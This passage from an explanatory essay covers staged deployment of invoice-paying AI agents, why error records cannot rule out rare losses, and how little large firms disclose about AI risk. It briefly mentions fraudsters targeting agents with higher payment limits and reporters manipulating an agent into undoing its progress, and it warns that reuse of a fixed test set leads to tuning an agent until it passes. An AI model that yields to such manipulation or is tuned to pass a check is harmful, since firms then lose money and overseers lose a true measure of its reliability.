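Finally, the firm decides in advance what will reduce the agent's authority. The agent might go straight back to parallel running after an action outside its permitted purpose, even a harmless one, or after a change to a new version of the model. If the supplier allows it, the firm can keep using the old version until the new one has processed a fixed set of past invoices, including every one the agent has got wrong. But if the firm reuses this set many times, someone may adjust the agent until it passes, and the results will no longer show how well it handles new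 invoices.

### How much a record can prove

Supporters of staged deployment can point to Project Vend. The first phase exposed many mistakes, the losses were limited to some metal cubes and snacks, and Anthropic corrected many of the mistakes within the year. A firm can make a sensible decision with only a rough idea of an agent's error rate. In the original invoice example, it only needs to know whether the rate is above or below one in 240, which it can find out within days or weeks. Firms also hire clerks without knowing their error rates, and give them more authority as they prove themselves.

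The comparison with clerks is weaker than it looks. An unreliable clerk handles only some of a firm's invoices, while an agent handles all of them. The agent's underlying model may also be replaced before testing is finished. Andon Labs tested at least six successive Claude models between February and August 2026. The subsidiary takes five or six weeks to process the 12,000 invoices in the last row of the table, so it might just finish before the model changes, but it would need five years to process the 600,000 required to rule out a rare $3 million loss.

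Giving an agent more authority can also attract new dangers. A fraudster has much more reason to study an agent that can pay $20,000 than one that can pay $500. The agent's record from the early stages then covers a period before anyone was seriously trying to deceive it. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters undid months of progress without any change to the model, because they approached the agent with a different attitude from earlier customers.

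Staged deployment can let a business estimate the risk of frequent errors, but only for one version of an agent doing one kind of work. A clean record does not justify removing the daily total cap, because the cap guards against rare and shared faults, which the record can hardly reveal.

### What large firms disclose

To judge an agent's error rate, investors, customers and other firms would need to know which model a company uses, how many decisions it has checked, how many were wrong and what happened after each update. Companies publish much less. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none. The paper estimates that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none (95 per cent confidence interval 54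 to 70).

Of the 100 largest companies, 96 use AI in their work or products, but only 18 acknowledged that it may not perform reliably. Six mentioned people relying on it too much, and one mentioned risks from several agents interacting. Although 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, they rarely connected these measures to a particular risk, so a reader can't tell whether "human oversight" means a clerk who checks payments or a committee that meets twice a year.

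A company that discloses no controls may still have them. Saeri and colleagues studied public statements, not internal practice, and most of the documents date from before March 2026. They asked 178 of the companies for corrections, but only 16 responded. The sample also leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have some good reasons to keep details private, since a fraudster who knew a company's payment cap would know how much to ask for. But a company can report how many decisions it checked and how many were wrong without revealing its caps.

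Reporting schemes don't yet include this. The voluntary framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process has included questions about agents since May 2026, but a company can complete it without naming any risk it faces or saying which measure addresses which risk.

Shared records would help most with the failures that no firm can measure alone. If 100 firms of the subsidiary's size pooled their results, they would have data on 600,000 invoices in less than three weeks, perhaps before their models changed, whereas one firm would need five years. Firms that use the same model may all have the same fault on the same day, so their invoices would not count as independent evidence. But if one firm had a fault, the other 99 would hear about it and could suspend their agents before the next payment run.
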